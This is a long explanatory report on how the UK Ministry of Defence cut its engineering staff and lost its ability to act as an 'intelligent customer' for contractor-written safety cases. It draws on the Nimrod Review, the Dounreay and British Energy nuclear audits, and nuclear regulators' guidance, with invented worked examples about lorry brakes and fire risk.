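# The loss of engineering expertise in the UK Ministry of Defence and the intelligent customer problem

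## Who writes and who judges a safety case for British military equipment?

An intelligent customer is an organisation that can recognise when it needs technical work, and can specify, supervise, evaluate and accept that work when others do it. The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) constantly needs this ability because private companies design most of the aircraft, ships and vehicles that the British armed forces use. From the 1990s the MoD cut its technical staff and moved engineering work to industry. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave into the loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft with 14 people on board, found that the MoD team in charge had failed to act as an intelligent customer "at any stage" of the work on the aircraft's safety case.

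A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024), in the MoD's manual for the teams that buy its equipment, takes its definition from a defence standard, which adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The definition includes the use and the setting because a helicopter that is safe for carrying passengers between airfields may be unsafe for landing in dust at night.

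"Acceptably safe" equipment can still carry some risk. The risk's owner must reduce it until the effort of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the gain (engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable"), and must then judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That judgement requires engineering knowledge, because someone has to know what other designs or precautions were available.

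Before 1974, most British safety rules prescribed particular precautions, industry by industry, usually after an accident. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set goals and let employers work out how to meet them. Hazardous industries adopted safety cases to show that they had met those goals. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, traces this history in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, through the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when an explosion and fires on an oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, held that a safety case is how an operator demonstrates to itself that its activities are safe, which makes a regulator's approval secondary.

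In an invented example, the army is buying a lorry, and the safety case includes the claim that a fully loaded lorry can stop on any hill its drivers will meet, even if half of its braking system fails. The argument is that the steepest road on the planned routes rises one metre in every six, that the lorry has two independent brake circuits, and that either circuit alone can stop it on a slope of one in five. The evidence is a drawing of the circuits and the manufacturer's record of 30 test stops on a one-in-five slope with one circuit disconnected. The argument explains why the drawing and the test record matter, and they give the reader a reason to believe the argument.

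A real safety case contains hundreds of such claims, arranged in layers. In a worked example, the Military Aviation Authority splits the claim that an aircrew is competent into three: that its members have qualified, that they have flown recently enough, and that someone assesses them periodically. Each part needs its own records, and someone has to maintain and check them, because an unchecked logbook proves little. The evidence for a complex aircraft can be vast, so officials sign a safety case report, which summarises the argument and the evidence at one point in the project. ASEMS Online states that officials can approve only the report, not the underlying body of evidence as such. The person who signs therefore relies heavily on someone having examined that evidence in detail.

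### What each party does

The contractor that designs the equipment is the natural author of the safety case because it holds the drawings, the calculations and most of the test data. Under the procedure on ASEMS Online, the contractor will often develop the safety case and maintain it through the life of the system on the MoD's behalf. The project team and the users are supposed to contribute, especially on how the equipment will operate in practice.

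The project team is the customer and usually belongs to Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MoD body that buys equipment and supports it in service. From about 1998 the ministry called such a team an Integrated Project Team (IPT), and each IPT managed one type of equipment, including its safety case. The project owns the safety case, whoever drafts it. The team commissions it and agrees in the contract when reports are due, typically before trials, before production, on entry into service and after any significant design change.

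Named individuals accept safety cases. A senior official delegates personal safety authority to a subordinate by letter, and the subordinate may delegate part of it further down. A leaflet on these delegations (DE&S, 2024) sets out a chain from the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, to the DE&S chief executive and then through four tiers of staff. Holders of the top tier must be chartered engineers, though the chief executive and the director of engineering can waive the rule. The delegated member of the project who authorises a safety case report accepts responsibility for the risks.

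Other people sign too, but their signatures carry less weight. On ASEMS Online, to "agree" a report means to confirm that it fairly represents the current situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory". The qualification is honest, but it allows a committee whose members know little about fuel systems to agree a report on one without breaking any rule.

An independent safety adviser, also called an auditor or assessor in MoD papers, is a person or firm outside the project who assesses or audits its safety work. The general procedure refers to the auditor "if appointed", and leaves the rules for each kind of equipment to set when an auditor must endorse the report. A project that has an auditor should resolve the auditor's observations before anyone authorises the report. A project may reject specialist advice, but it must then record its reasons, and DE&S also requires its senior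 staff to inform the official accountable for the whole programme. Taking the advice does not shift responsibility to the adviser.

The armed service that operates the equipment is responsible for its safety in use. The service's duty holder, a named person usually in the chain of command, is legally accountable for operating it safely and for keeping risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A safety case may properly conclude that the equipment is not safe enough. The duty holder then decides whether to use it anyway, for example because of overriding military need. For land equipment, the duty holder and the project team sign the safety case jointly.

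Safety cases for aircraft work somewhat differently. Once an aircraft is in service, a duty holder in the operating service owns the whole safety case, which covers crews, training and airfields as well as the machine. The authority responsible for the type's airworthiness (its fitness to fly without undue risk) owns the part about the design. The Military Aviation Authority's current regulation, *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment*, requires the airworthiness authority to own and manage an assessment that is built from claims, arguments and evidence and open to independent evaluation.

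The last party is the safety regulator, which for most military activity is the Defence Safety Authority (DSA). It writes defence safety regulations, inspects against them and investigates accidents. Its sanctions range from a corrective action report to removing the approval that a unit needs to operate its equipment. Its *DSA Annual Assurance Report* (2026) records that the authority's aviation arm used these powers to stop all crewed flying at one unit in the year to March 2026. As with the adviser, though, a regulator's approval does not relieve the project of responsibility for safety.

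### Buyer, operator and regulator in one ministry

Apart from the contractor and any outside adviser, all these parties belong to the MoD. The ministry buys the equipment, the armed services operate it, and ministry staff regulate much of it. The Military Aviation Authority acknowledges in its manual that the MoD is normally both the creator of the risk and the regulator. The remedy is to keep the regulator organisationally separate within the ministry, so that the people who prepare a safety argument do not also declare it acceptable.

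The Ministry of Defence's *Charter for the Defence Safety Authority* (2023) gives the DSA operational independence. A serving three-star officer leads the authority and has the right to go directly to the Defence Secretary when normal channels fail. Normally that officer answers to the Defence Secretary through the Second Permanent Secretary, the same post that headed the DE&S delegation chain in the 2024 leaflet. The regulator's and the buyer's lines of authority therefore met one step below the minister. The DSA is well separated from any single project, but much less so from the department whose budget and priorities shape every project.

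Outside bodies have less power over the MoD than over a private firm. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of workplace safety, can serve notices on the ministry but cannot prosecute it, and issues a formal Crown Censure instead. According to the Defence Safety Authority (DSA), its only action against the MoD in the year to March 2026 was one lower-level notice, over a poor assessment of noise risks. In nuclear work, the ministry is exempt from some safety statutes. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which is part of the DSA, oversees safety in the defence nuclear programmes under a policy that requires results at least as good as the law would require.

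In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own share of the work. The Military Aviation Authority defends the single military case by arguing that airlines fly in a stable, well-understood setting and military aircraft do not. This is a fair reason to combine the arguments, but combining them also concentrates the work of reviewing them.

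The DSA describes the ministry's checks as three lines of defence: the people who run an activity and own its risks, then internal assurance, then the DSA itself. The DSA directs its limited staff to the areas of greatest risk, so it cannot repeat the project team's review of every safety case. If the team misses a flaw in the contractor's reasoning, few people outside the ministry could find it.

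### The organisations and their dates

The MoD has reorganised these functions several times, and responsibility for a given safety case has moved with them. In late 1997 it hired the consultancy McKinsey to review the Procurement Executive, which then bought its equipment. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in the Nimrod inquiry report describes how McKinsey's proposals, including project teams, became a central part of the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. For some years afterwards, one organisation bought new equipment while another, the Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO), looked after equipment already in service and was therefore responsible for the safety cases of ageing aircraft.

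The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 in response to Haddon-Cave's recommendations. The ministry's *MAA charter* called the new regulator "independent and autonomous" and kept it within the department. Five years later, the Defence Safety Authority brought the MAA together with the ministry's other safety regulators, according to the ministry's *New Defence Safety Authority launched today*.

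| Body | Dates | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement Executive | Until the reforms that followed the 1998 review | Bought new equipment |
| Defence Procurement Agency | From those reforms until 2007 | Took over the buying of new equipment |
| Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO) | 2000 to 2007 | Supported equipment in service |
| Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) | Since 2007 | Merged the two functions; buys equipment and supports it |
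| Military Aviation Authority | Since April 2010 | Regulates military flying; part of the DSA since 2015 |
| Defence Safety Authority (DSA) | Since April 2015 | Regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents |

A further reorganisation is under way. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex E* (2026) divides defence into four top-level areas, including the National Armaments Director Group. DE&S now works within that group, and its senior staff speak under the group's name in DE&S's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, published for the twentieth anniversary of the accident.

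### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer who knows much less than the author of a safety case can check the document's form but not whether its claims are true. In the lorry example, a reader who knows nothing about brakes can confirm that the claim has an argument beneath it, that the test record exists and is signed, and that one in five is steeper than one in six. The same reader is unlikely to ask whether the brakes were cold at the start of each stop. Brakes lose force as they heat up, and they are hot near the bottom of a long mountain descent. If all 30 stops began with cold brakes, the lorry may still run away on such a descent, even if the safety case is complete and tidy.

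Checking the form of a safety case has some value, because a patient reader with no special training can find a hazard that has no precaution against it, or a claim that rests on a missing report. The MoD has a tool that compares a delivered safety case report with a generic model of an ideal one so that teams can identify gaps. This kind of comparison reveals missing material more readily than false claims.

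Reviewers who cannot test the substance of a safety case tend to check the procedure instead. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases, including audits that looked at the process behind a case more than its content. He noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had heard the same complaint about the railways. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The inspector thought this might be partly because the auditors lacked skill and partly because they believed their job was only to check compliance. Citing Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, Haddon-Cave added that writing a safety case and challenging one are separate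 skills, and that the second is too often missing.

The MoD's written procedure sets a much higher standard than this. ASEMS Online ranks arguments based on direct evidence about the product above those based on how the company developed it, and calls for people to challenge the case throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute" it. That takes people who can imagine failures the system's engineers did not consider. The Defence Safety Authority's 2026 report found such people scarce in almost every part of defence, and linked the shortage directly to a weaker ability to define requirements and challenge suppliers.

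## What must an organisation know to be an intelligent customer?

Britain's nuclear regulators have worked out the most careful answer to this question, because they must decide whether a company that buys in much of its engineering still understands its own plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the country's nuclear sites. Each site has a licensee, the company legally responsible for safety there. Licensees hire contractors for everything from maintenance to writing safety cases, but cannot pass that responsibility to them. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors, sets out what a licensee must know to use contractors safely.

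ONR's definition of an intelligent customer covers the abilities already listed, from recognising that work is needed to accepting the result, and includes setting suitable standards for the work. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) adds that the licensee must "own the outputs".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes nuclear safety standards, defines an intelligent customer more briefly, as an organisation or individual with the competence to specify the scope and standard of a product or service and then assess whether what arrives meets the specification. The agency also describes an "informed customer", which must itself keep the competence to judge a product against the applicable safety requirements.

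The shorter definition leaves out the first of ONR's abilities, noticing that work is needed. Suppose the army in the earlier lorry example had asked the manufacturer for 30 test stops on a one-in-five slope and never mentioned hot brakes. The manufacturer could meet that specification in full, and a customer who checked the results only against the specification would accept a dangerous lorry. The IAEA's "informed customer" wording partly closes this gap, since safety requirements may cover things the buyer forgot to specify.

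The term "intelligent customer" has little to do with commercial skill, since a department can negotiate an excellent price for a safety case that none of its staff understand. British construction bodies and government property managers use "intelligent client" for an organisation that runs its projects and contracts well, but ONR warns its inspectors that the two terms overlap without being equivalent.

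### Where the knowledge sits

A licensee keeps a record, called the nuclear baseline, of every post and role that could affect nuclear safety. The baseline includes the core safety capability, which is the knowledge, experience and staff that the licensee must keep in-house to stay in control of safety. The intelligent customer and design authority functions are both part of this capability.

The design authority is responsible for knowing the plant's design and keeping its basis for safety sound until the plant is dismantled. ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025) expects it to be independent of the people who run the plant, with a reporting line to the board and the power to reject design changes. At a minimum, its staff must understand why the design is as it is, the research behind it, the assumptions in it, and the tests and calculations that showed it to be adequate. They should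 also be able to reproduce a design calculation if necessary, though ONR accepts that this will normally depend on a close contractual relationship with a "responsible designer", often the firm that designed the plant. The design authority must then be an intelligent customer for that firm's work.

ONR counts the responsible designer as an outside resource, not part of the licensee's core, however long the relationship lasts. The licensee also needs a plan in case the designer goes out of business or changes owner.

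ONR expects to find intelligent customer roles in maintenance, procurement, computing, training and decommissioning as well as design, so a large licensee has many people in such roles. Its board is the ultimate intelligent customer. Oversight may vary with the danger, so a licensee can watch a contractor who paints offices less closely than one who inspects a reactor vessel.

Military nuclear work differs from this pattern because the design authority for submarine reactors and nuclear warheads is separate from the licensee. A central body under contract to the MoD provides the design authority service to several sites. The licensee has a duty to co-operate intelligently with a design authority it does not control.

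### Who may hold it

ONR regards directly employed, competent staff as generally the most secure source of core safety capability, but it does not insist on direct employment. A licensee may also use staff seconded from a parent company, and "embedded contractors". These contractors work for another firm but go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, follow its procedures and culture, and need no more supervision than an employee. An embedded contractor may even act as the intelligent customer.

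The licensee must justify the balance between its own employees and everyone else. It must also show that it will have enough competent people at all times, and that seconded staff cannot return to their parent company, individually or as a group, unless the licensee has arranged for continuity. These conditions deal mainly with competence and continuity, and less with divided loyalty, which could arise when one contractor's employee judges another contractor's work. Divided loyalty also matters for the technical advice that the MoD buys.

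Even a directly employed expert can resign or fall ill, so ONR expects licensees to carry out a structured vulnerability assessment. This covers posts that only one person is competent to fill and essential tasks that depend on one specialist contractor. The licensee considers how scarce the skill is, how much the job depends on knowledge of the site, and how quickly it could find a replacement. It then has to act on the results, for example by training a successor, and review the assessment regularly.

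An inspector tests all this by choosing some contracted work and asking how the licensee knew that it needed outside expertise and how the work relates to the safety case. The inspector also asks how the licensee arrived at the specification, judged the technical quality of the bids, and decided that the winner was suitable for the task. Other questions cover how the licensee monitored the work's effect on safety and why it accepted the result. The licensee should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator, which is hard if only the contractor understands the arguments.

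An organisation needs to give reasons to answer these questions, and a tidy file or a full organisation chart does not supply them. ONR's baseline guide requires evidence that the people in post can realistically do their jobs to the required standard in the time they have, allowing for leave, sickness, training and other duties.

### Dounreay, 1998

Regulators began to press these demands in the late 1990s, after the industry had started to shed staff. Until then, most operators of British nuclear plants were state bodies with deep in-house technical expertise. The regulatory system suited these operators because it set goals and relied on the operator to know how to meet them.

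In August 1998, the Health and Safety Executive told other governments in *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance* that it would not set a limit on staff cuts in advance. It argued that a fixed limit would conflict with a system that left operators to justify their own decisions, and that the existing licences gave it "sufficient powers" to regulate such changes. It acknowledged that contracting out could move knowledge and experience from the licensee to a third party, but thought this should not be a problem if the contractor worked specifically in the nuclear field and stayed for the long term.

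By then a more troubling case was already under way at Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) ran the country's former centre for fast-reactor research. On 7 May 1998 a digger cut the electricity supply to the part of the site that handled nuclear fuel. The emergency supply also failed and the ventilation stopped, according to The Herald's *Inspectors begin Dounreay safety audit*. Four days later the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the nuclear regulator and part of the Health and Safety Executive, shut down all processing in the area.

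The inspectorate and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency started a full audit of safety management on 1 June 1998. The first item in the audit's terms of reference, as a minister gave them in Hansard (1998), was "the effects of contractorisation". *The Nimrod Review* dates the Dounreay events to 1999, but Hansard for 30 November 1998 records that UKAEA published its response to the audit that day.

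The auditors made 143 recommendations. *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay*, in The Independent, reported their finding that four years of reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base" that the site was poorly placed to carry out its main task of decommissioning itself. UKAEA depended too heavily on contractors for key functions. The auditors also suspected that UKAEA had been operating plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", according to *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* in The Irish Times. An owner without that knowledge cannot tell a contractor which risks to analyse. The audit nevertheless found no acute problems, and the chief inspector declared the site currently safe.

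UKAEA took some of the work back. The Independent reported that during 1998 it moved to transfer 20 managers from contractors to its own staff and to hire 40 more people. Nuclear Engineering International reported that UKAEA had completed the work for 89 of the audit's recommendations by the time of the regulators' final report. Most of the others concerned decommissioning and waste, which will take decades.

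### British Energy, 1999

Dounreay was an old research site with many problems, so its failings might have had little to do with contractors. British Energy is a better test. It was a private company, formed in 1996 to run eight of the country's more modern nuclear power stations through two subsidiaries, one in England and one in Scotland. Each subsidiary was a licensee, and both cut staff before privatisation and began further cuts soon after.

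The inspectorate examined the procedures for managing these cuts in 1997 and early 1998 and found them generally acceptable. It then began to worry about the companies' work, because they submitted poor safety reviews, missed deadlines for plant modifications, and gave technical advice of uneven quality. The inspectors had followed up each problem separately, but the problems came often enough to suggest a common cause. When British Energy proposed to merge the two subsidiaries' technical teams, the inspectorate would not agree to merge the safety-related functions until it had audited both companies.

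The audit report is attached to a filing by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American anti-nuclear group that was contesting the transfer of a US reactor's licence to a company half owned by British Energy. The group had also obtained a leaked earlier version, and complained that the published report reached the same conclusions but left out many of the detailed reasons.

The main team of eleven nuclear inspectors visited the two technical headquarters in March and April 1999 and some of the principal contractors in May, to see the relationship from both sides. They interviewed more than 250 people in confidence and checked what they heard against company documents. Earlier inspections had examined the procedure for cutting staff, and this one concentrated on the effects of the cuts.

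The English company had planned its cuts on the assumption that there would be less work, a policy it called "doing less, with less", but the work did not shrink. Managers filled the gaps with contractors, including people who had just left the company with voluntary severance payments, and the remaining engineers had to supervise them on top of their own jobs. Some worked significant overtime, which the company's records understated. The company had never defined the minimum range of skills it needed to keep, so it was cutting without knowing where to stop. In several specialist fields it had only one expert left.

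The inspectors welcomed the Scottish company's register of suitably qualified and experienced people, but in some technical fields it listed only contractors, and in at least one it listed nobody. Directors had assured the inspectors that no contractor would ever know more about a subject than the licensees did. Neither company had a policy on when to use contractors. In the English company, the inspectors found only one manager who had anything in writing about the intelligent customer role.

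To avoid losing people they needed, both companies required managers to meet certain conditions, such as providing a trained replacement, before an employee could leave under the programme. The inspectors found that managers had weakened some of these conditions to promises. For example, "provide a trained replacement before release" became "provide training", which no longer had to happen before the employee left. In some cases managers signed the justification after the person had gone. The safeguard still appeared to work on paper, which may be why earlier inspections of the procedure had missed the damage.

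The inspectorate told both companies to stop the planned staff cuts until they could show that their workload forecasts were reliable and that the cuts would not harm safety. The report, published in January 2000, made 103 recommendations. It also judged that the problems did not threaten the immediate safety of the stations, praised the staff as uniformly capable, and noted that some groups thought the cuts had made them more efficient.

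The audit is good evidence that a company with able and committed engineers can lose control of bought-in work within a few years, but weaker evidence that the loss had yet caused harm. The inspectors recommended that the Scottish company investigate whether lost corporate memory had contributed to incidents at its stations, so they evidently did not know.

The audit also cast doubt on the view in the 1998 report to other governments that long-term nuclear contractors should pose no problem. The inspectors found that the licensee's control of the work was particularly challenged by its closest and longest relationships with contractors. The Health and Safety Executive repeated the 1998 view in the report's 2001 edition but demanded more of the licensee. The 1998 edition required the licensee to be able to judge the consequences of departing from a contractor's recommendations, while the 2001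 edition required it to set the standards for the contractor's work, monitor performance against them, and act when the work fell short.

### Licence Condition 36

Between the audit and the publication of its report, the inspectorate added Licence Condition 36 to nuclear site licences. The condition treats a change to the organisation much as other conditions treat a change to the plant. Under the current text, given in ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, the licensee must provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources to operate the site safely. It must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, classify each change by its importance to safety, and document why the change is safe. If ONR directs it to halt a change, it must do so, and it cannot resume the change without ONR's consent.

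In 1998 the Health and Safety Executive had said that its existing powers were enough. Under the new condition, the regulator still does not fix staff numbers in advance, and the licensee proposes and defends its own. But the burden of proof is now on the licensee before people leave, and the regulator has an explicit power to stop a reorganisation. The MoD adopted a similar rule for itself only much later.

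Inspectors also look out for "salami slicing", in which a licensee makes a large cut through a series of small ones, each too minor to attract scrutiny. The condition covers changes at headquarters, in technical centres and on the board, as well as at the sites.

The condition is still in use. ONR's *Dounreay inspection ID 53382* (2024) examined whether another reorganisation at Dounreay was affecting safety. Licensees sometimes stop staff cuts themselves. Sellafield, the country's most complex nuclear site, had agreed with the Treasury to reduce its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 over a decade, but its board dropped the plan in 2023 over safety fears, according to Civil Service World's *NAO* (2024).

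### Doing the analysis and challenging it

None of these rules specifies how deep a customer's knowledge must be. If it had to match the contractor's, there would be little point in hiring the contractor. ONR says that when a contractor prepares a safety case, the licensee "need not necessarily" be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself. But it must be able to confirm that the contractor is competent, has followed an appropriate method, and has used the right data and assumptions. It must also understand the limits of the analysis and what the results mean for the rest of the safety case, and be able to question the work and lead the presentation of the arguments.

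The British Energy auditors used a tougher test, set out in Appendix 1 of their report (in the copy filed by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service). An intelligent customer group should be able to understand what is in the safety case, notice what is missing, and compare the assumptions on paper with the real plant. Its members need to "know what they don't know" and how much that ignorance matters to the judgement they are making. The simplest way to recognise such a group, according to the appendix, is to ask whether it could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared, and the next question is when it last did so.

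The two standards are closer than they look, because the appendix accepts that an in-house team will be unable to do some work and must then be able to specify it and lead the contractors who do it. The main difference is that the appendix also covers how people stay competent. Engineers who only read other people's analyses gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot a bad one, so the appendix says they should practise their specialism, take part in research, and do the original thinking about their plant's particular hazards. ONR's distinction describes what a customer must be able to do when it reviews a report. To still be able to do this ten years later, the customer probably needs some of its staff to do real analysis in the meantime.

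Keeping specialists expert costs money. It also limits how much each person can supervise because, according to the appendix, the technical work specialists must do themselves to remain expert leaves them less time to control contractors. A licensee that sets its staff numbers by counting contracts will therefore have too few people.

### An example: a fire-risk analysis

A hypothetical site stores used nuclear fuel in a pond of water. Two pumps keep the water cool, and either can do so alone. The pumps are in adjoining rooms, separated by a fire-resistant wall with a fire door. The site's licensee hires a contractor to work out how often a fire would disable both pumps. The licensee's own safety limit is once in 50,000 years.

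The contractor reports a figure of once in 100,000 years. It estimates that a serious fire will start in one of the rooms once in 100 years, that the sprinklers will fail to control one such fire in 20, and that the wall and door will fail to contain one in 50 of those. Multiplying 100 by 20 by 50 gives 100,000. The report is well organised, the arithmetic is correct, and the estimated frequency is half the limit. A reviewer with no knowledge of fires or pumps would have no reason to reject it.

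A competent customer would ask questions like these:

| Question | Knowledge needed to ask it and judge the answer |
|---|---|
| Does the analysis cover every fire that could stop the cooling? | Everything the pumps depend on, including power and control cables elsewhere in the building |
| Why one fire in 100 years? | Which plants the figure comes from, and how much oil, cable and welding work these rooms contain |
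| Is the fire door always shut? | How operators and maintenance crews really use the rooms |
| Could the fire disable the sprinklers as well? | Cable and pipe routes, and when it is legitimate to multiply probabilities |
| Does the computer model of the fire suit rooms of this size and shape? | What experiments its developers tested it against, and where its approximations break down |
| Who did the analysis, and who checked it? | What training and experience a good fire analyst has |
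| Which assumption matters most to the result? | How each input affects the final figure |
| What must the site do to keep the result true? | How the safety case connects to operating rules, maintenance and design changes |

Suppose an operator, asked about the door, says that maintenance crews prop it open for hoses about a tenth of the time. Because an open door can't stop a fire, the chance that the fire spreads rises from 2 per cent to nearly 12 per cent. The site can then expect to lose both pumps about once in 17,000 years, far more often than its limit allows.

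Now suppose the door stays shut, but an electrical engineer finds that the cable powering the sprinkler pump runs through the same rooms. If a fire there burns through the cable before the sprinklers start, the sprinklers will fail every time, and the contractor was wrong to treat their failure as independent of the fire. The figure becomes once in 5,000 years. With both faults together, it is about once in 850 years.

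The customer found both errors without running the contractor's fire model, but it needed people who between them knew the rooms, could trace the cables, and understood why the multiplication was valid only if the failures were independent. The question about the computer model is harder because it takes someone who has worked with such models.

British Energy's English subsidiary was at risk of losing this kind of knowledge. The auditors told it to define the expertise it needed to be an "intelligent user" of the computer programs in its safety analyses. They also told it to put more resources into fire protection and to review its decision to abolish the post of company fire safety officer.

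## How did the MoD lose its in-house engineers?

An outside inspectorate noticed that British Energy was losing its engineers and made it stop, but no outside body could make the MoD keep its aircraft engineers. The fullest account of what happened to them is Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* in *The Nimrod Review*, which the government published on 28 October 2009. Because the inquiry concerned a Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft, the chapter concentrates on the RAF and contains much less about the people who looked after ships and army vehicles.

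### The RAF's engineers in the 1990s

In the mid-1990s one officer, the Chief Engineer RAF, was accountable for the airworthiness of every aircraft the air force flew. The Chief Engineer was a three-star officer, one rank below a service chief, who set airworthiness policy and reported to the Air Force Board, which runs the service. Below the Chief Engineer was a two-star officer, then a layer of one-star officers, and then the teams that managed each type of aircraft. These teams were the forerunners of the Integrated Project Teams (IPTs).

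A non-engineer could hold a post in this management chain only if qualified engineers held the posts directly above and below it. The rule matters because technical warnings are passed up the chain. If an engineer reports a worrying pattern of cracks to a supply officer, the officer may not see why it is worrying, but an engineer one level up can still ask the right question. Two non-engineers in a row could stop the warning altogether, even if neither was careless.

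A wing commander and four squadron leaders audited the teams full time. They examined each team's procedures and also sampled its decisions, which takes much longer. One witness told Haddon-Cave that this number of people "allowed you to do a lot of digging". The auditors reported to the two-star officer who had delegated airworthiness authority to the teams.

Each aircraft type also had a periodic Support Authority Review. The Chief Engineer chaired it in person, with other senior engineers present, and the officers in charge of the aircraft had to justify its airworthiness under questioning. General Sir Sam Cowan, who later ran the organisation that took over this work, called the reviews "grand theatre" and remarked on the gap in rank between the chairman and the "poor chap" who had to answer to him. Haddon-Cave replied that this was the point. Officers prepared carefully because they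 expected the Chief Engineer to find any weaknesses, and a former head of engineering policy recalled that anyone who did not know exactly what was happening to their fleet would get "skinned alive".

A review like this depends heavily on who asks the questions. The two Chief Engineers of the period, Sir Michael Alcock and Sir Colin Terry, were both distinguished aviation engineers. A chairman without their knowledge could have followed the same agenda and learned very little.

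The Inspectorate of Flight Safety worked outside the chain of engineering managers. Its head, a one-star officer, monitored the RAF's incident reports, flew with crews when visiting their stations, and had to stay in practice as an aircraft captain. The inspectorate also reviewed the airworthiness of whole fleets. At Strike Command, which ran the front-line squadrons, a group of engineers called the Role Office analysed incident trends and audited the stations.

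Haddon-Cave thought the years under Alcock and Terry, from 1994 to 1999, were probably the "golden period" for airworthiness in recent times. Even then, the RAF's audits of ageing aircraft, which the Nimrods first underwent in 1993, covered only structure. They did not include systems such as fuel and hydraulics until September 2006, the month of the accident.

### The Nimrod review of 1998

In 1997 two senior RAF leaders asked the Inspectorate of Flight Safety to review the Nimrod fleet, which was nearly 30 years old. The review team reported on 24 July 1998. It found too few people, declining experience, poor morale and general overstretch, and said that these problems directly affected the force's ability to do its job safely. The Nimrod squadrons were trying to fly as much as they had in the past with far fewer staff and fewer serviceable aircraft.

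The team traced most of its other concerns to the conflict between shrinking resources and steady or growing demands. It concluded that only very attentive managers could keep such a fleet airworthy. At a meeting that September, officials dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". An official brief the next month expressed regret that some of the report reflected gossip and "whinges" more than factual data.

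The complaint about data had some basis, since much of what the team reported came from conversations with people at the base. But an organisation that is losing experienced staff will often hear about it first as grumbling, because the staff notice the loss before it shows up in statistics. When Haddon-Cave visited the same base in 2008, the rank and file told him many of the same things.

### The 20 per cent target

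The government published its Strategic Defence Review in the same year. The review was partly meant to save money, and McKinsey had promised large savings, including £35 million to £50 million a year from cutting the procurement organisation's running costs by a fifth.

For engineers, the most important of McKinsey's ideas was to organise people by project. Engineers had mostly worked for other engineers. Now everyone who dealt with a type of aircraft worked for a single team leader, who had to deliver on time and within budget. The ministry created about 100 of these integrated project teams (IPTs) and gave them wide freedom. It also removed layers of management above them, including technical staff who had audited their work, to "empower" the leaders.

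Each team had a project engineer, whose job was to defend safety and good engineering when they conflicted with cost or schedule. A senior official told Haddon-Cave that "Project Engineers were lonely." A team leader who was a qualified engineer could choose to take this post too, as Group Captain George Baber, the leader of the Nimrod team, did. This was standard practice and Baber was well qualified, but it made the same person responsible for cost and schedule and for defending safety and good engineering against them.

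On 1 April 2000 the three services' logistics organisations merged into the Defence Logistics Organisation (DLO). Its first chief, Cowan, sent all 43,000 staff a plan to cut what the DLO spent on delivering its services by 20 per cent by 2005. The ministry was already imposing a 3 per cent cut in the defence budget over three years and assuming efficiency gains of 3 per cent a year for four years. It deducted the expected savings from budgets at the start of each year.

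Cowan told Haddon-Cave that the 20 per cent figure came "entirely from me" and could have been 15 or 25. He had not assessed the overall risks of the target and thought he did not need to, because it was an aspiration and managers would assess each measure when they proposed it. Haddon-Cave disagreed. He found that staff had taken the target as an order, and that separate assessments did not remove the need to consider the effect of the whole programme at the outset.

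Made-up numbers can illustrate the second point. If 40 teams each give up one analyst, every team leader may be right that their own team can cope, but none of them has to consider who will compare faults across the 40 teams once all the analysts have gone. Nuclear inspectors watch for the same problem, known as salami slicing.

Cowan had a case for reform. The services had been running three separate supply chains, and Haddon-Cave agreed that they duplicated a great deal of work. The savings the ministry reported to Parliament in 2002 came from measures such as merging the supply chains, holding less stock and closing almost 1,000 headquarters posts. An organisation can make savings like these without losing its engineering knowledge.

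The DLO's cost-cutting initiatives were also far too small. By 2002 it had started more than 900 of them but had reduced its costs by only 5.6 per cent, with nearly half of the time gone. The ministry brought McKinsey back, and in September 2002 McKinsey recommended cutting the DLO's workforce by 20 to 40 per cent from its April level. The ministry accepted. The new programme was supposed to turn the DLO from mainly a "Provider" into an "intelligent Decider", which sounds much like an intelligent customer. But the target was a percentage of the whole workforce, so it didn't help managers work out which engineers an intelligent decider has to keep.

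Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger took over the DLO that month. He was a career helicopter pilot, neither an engineer nor a logistician, and told Haddon-Cave that he had not thought himself fully qualified. He had never seen a clear plan for reaching the target and had "no idea" whether it was achievable. He speeded up the programme anyway. Every IPT had to cut the total cost of owning its equipment by 10 per cent by March 2004 and by another 10 per cent a year later.

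Like British Energy, the ministry had underestimated how much work lay ahead. The Strategic Defence Review assumed that British forces would not fight two wars at once, but troops were already in Afghanistan when Pledger arrived, and the invasion of Iraq followed in March 2003. The savings targets did not change, even though the Nimrods were flying much more and their replacement, due in 2005, had been delayed to 2009.

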